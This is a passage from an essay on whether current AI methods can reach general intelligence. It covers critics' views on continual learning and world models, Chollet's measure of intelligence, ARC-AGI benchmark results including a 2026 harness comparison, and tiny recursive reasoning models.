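Sutskever concludes from this that AI is returning to an age of research. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could invest in a recipe that reliably worked. He doubts that a further hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He still expects the best systems to need a lot of compute, but says a new idea can be proved without it, citing AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, which ran on two GPUs. Patel points out that people adopted the transformer only as it kept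 working at larger scales.

Sutskever's view deserves attention because he was among the first to bet on scaling. But it also suits his company, which has less money for compute than its rivals. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them for commercial reasons, so nobody else can judge whether they would work.

One reply is that models will develop continual learning by themselves, as they developed in-context learning, which nobody designed but which helped them predict text. Patel suggested to Karpathy that if developers reward a model over many sessions, it will likewise learn to write useful notes or update a memory. Karpathy wasn't persuaded, because the model still starts each session from the same weights. Amodei thinks continual learning may not even be necessary, because broad training and very long contexts could cover most of what an employee learns.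 A context of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, or some 50 hours of reading, which is much less than a year's experience in a job.

### Models of the world

LeCun thinks language models lack an understanding of how the physical world behaves, and that they can't learn it from text. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy (*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*).

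His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns a video frame into a compact description, and another predicts the description of what comes next. Because the system doesn't predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, it predicts the results of several possible actions and picks the action whose result is closest to its goal.

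Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, is the best evidence that this can work. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of Internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then control arms in two unfamiliar laboratories well enough to pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. That is impressive for so little robot data, but moving objects is a long way from general intelligence, and the million hours of video show that this approach needs a lot of data too.

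LeCun has also argued that language models must fail at long tasks because errors accumulate. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that n tokens all stay on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens, about 0.005% for 10,000 and about 2 in 10²² for 50,000. But the formula gives the chance of a correct answer only if the model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models, which are still transformers that produce one token at a time, often write tens of thousands of tokens, correct errors along the way and reach correct answers. Generating text this way therefore doesn't make failure at long tasks inevitable.

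Researchers have directly tested whether predicting text produces a model of the world. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network formed an internal model of the board, although its training data never showed one. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

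In a 2024 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, a transformer trained on taxi routes through Manhattan learned enough to predict typical journeys without learning the street map. It gave valid directions almost every time, but the map implied by its answers contained roads that could not have existed. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the share of valid routes fell to 67%.

So LeCun is wrong if he means that a text predictor can't form a model of the world, but he is right that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a good model. Sutton objects instead that a language model isn't surprised when events contradict its expectations, by which he means that it doesn't change. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message does find out what happened and can try something else. But its weights usually stay the same until the developer next trains it, so the remaining part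 of Sutton's objection is about continual learning.

### Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence

All these critics say in one way or another that models know a lot but learn badly. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to make this measurable in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a high score on a task reveals little about intelligence, since a developer can obtain almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. In simplified form, his measure is:

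intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the information it gains from practice. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that practice. Chollet defined all three using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly.

Under the formula, the argument about evolution matters much less, because calling pre-training "evolution" only moves trillions of tokens from experience to priors and leaves the total of the two unchanged. People have at most a gigabyte of genome and a few years of childhood, so they score well by this measure, while language models score badly.

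However, whether a system counts as AGI depends on what it can do, not on how efficiently it learned. A company can train one model and run a million copies, so it can afford extremely inefficient training. Inefficient learning prevents AGI only where there is little to learn from, as with a new branch of science or, in Sutton's example, a particular client.

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test learning with as little help from prior knowledge as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rules require only simple ideas, such as counting and symmetry. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, solved about 5%, although outsiders estimate that it was trained with about a hundred times as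 much compute as GPT-3.

In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation per puzzle. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public practice puzzles, but earlier contestants who did much worse had done the same. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 a puzzle.

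This is among the clearest evidence on record against the claim, as someone might have stated it in 2020, that computing power and a versatile architecture are enough. The ability hardly improved while training compute grew a hundredfold, then improved sharply when developers taught models to reason before answering. But what had been missing was a training method for an ordinary transformer, and that method was useful only because the model had already been trained with a great deal of compute.

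### Seven million weights

In 2025 some extremely small networks did surprisingly well on the same puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million weights, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) then simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights, 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

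The small network holds the puzzle, its current answer and a block of numbers that serves as scratch space. It updates the scratch space several times, uses the result to improve the answer, and repeats this process up to 16 times. It reuses the same few layers at every step, so it can take many steps in sequence with very few weights. This is another way around the limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, without writing out a chain of thought.

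The tiny model can solve only these puzzles, and it trains on worked examples from the same puzzles it will have to solve, so its success doesn't show that scale is unnecessary. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to zero when the network's input label for each puzzle was replaced with a blank or random one. Taking the most common answer across 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added about 11 percentage points. The model reached most of its accuracy after the first round of revision.

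The ARC Prize Foundation had reached a similar view of the earlier model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). An ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in the same setup, so the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little. Repeatedly refining the answer helped a lot, but researchers still disagree about what this refinement does. Work cited in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes it both as a way of improving a policy and as a search for a stable state.

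The tiny models are therefore good evidence that, on a narrow family of problems, parameter counts are a poor guide to performance and looping can replace size. But they lack nearly all the knowledge a general system needs, so they aren't evidence that anyone could build one that small.

### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the test, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things, so the test covers much of what Sutton says language models lack. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people.

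| Date (2026) | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | At release | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Verified by ARC Prize | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The first score comes from the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, and the others from its reports *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Both Astra scores are from the same model on the same day. A harness is the software that shows a model what is happening in a game and passes on its moves. The foundation's Standard harness works the same way for every company's model, so 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which determine what information the model has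 available during a long game.

Better handling of memory, with no change to the weights, apparently raised the score by 37 points. This partly supports the critics, because the model alone did not retain what it had learned well enough to play like a person. It also supports their opponents, because ordinary software outside the network fixed the problem without a new theory of learning. However, the memory lasts only for the game, so the result is weak evidence about whether such a system could learn a job over a year.

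The rise from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months is hard to reconcile with the view that current methods can't learn from interaction. It is less certain how much of the rise came from general ability. By Chollet's measure, it matters a great deal whether Astra had been trained on thousands of similar games, and outsiders can't check its training data. OpenAI says Astra has saturated the test, while the ARC Prize Foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

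Chollet has proposed a different sign of AGI, that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. It took five years for a model to do well on the first ARC test, and about six months on the third.

### Barriers that disappeared

Researchers who expect present methods to suffice have seen many predictions about the limits of these methods fail. In early 2022, LeCun predicted that not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would ever learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, because he thought no text explains anything so obvious. Chatbots answered such questions correctly within about a year. Zador's prediction about language failed almost as quickly. In his February interview, Amodei recalled people saying that models could handle grammar but not meaning, and later that they couldn't reason. He expects the remaining objections to be proved wrong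 too.

The point about the critics' record is fair, but the earlier barriers were overcome in different ways. Everyday knowledge about tables and objects came largely from training bigger models on more text, as the sufficiency claim predicts. Competition mathematics and the ARC puzzles needed reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, and the best score on ARC-AGI-3 needed special software for memory. Amodei's version of the claim can include all of these, because his list of what matters has always contained more than compute. Adding more methods to the list makes his claim easier to defend, but also makes it less about compute.

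In October 2025, Karpathy agreed that the remaining problems are solvable but thought they would take about a decade. He admitted that this estimate was mostly intuition from some 15 years of watching other people's predictions. When he reproduced a 1989 digit-recognition network and applied 33 years of algorithmic improvements, he halved its error, but further gains also required more data and computation. He expects AI systems in the 2030s to still be giant neural networks trained by gradient descent, but with many changes that nobody has made yet.
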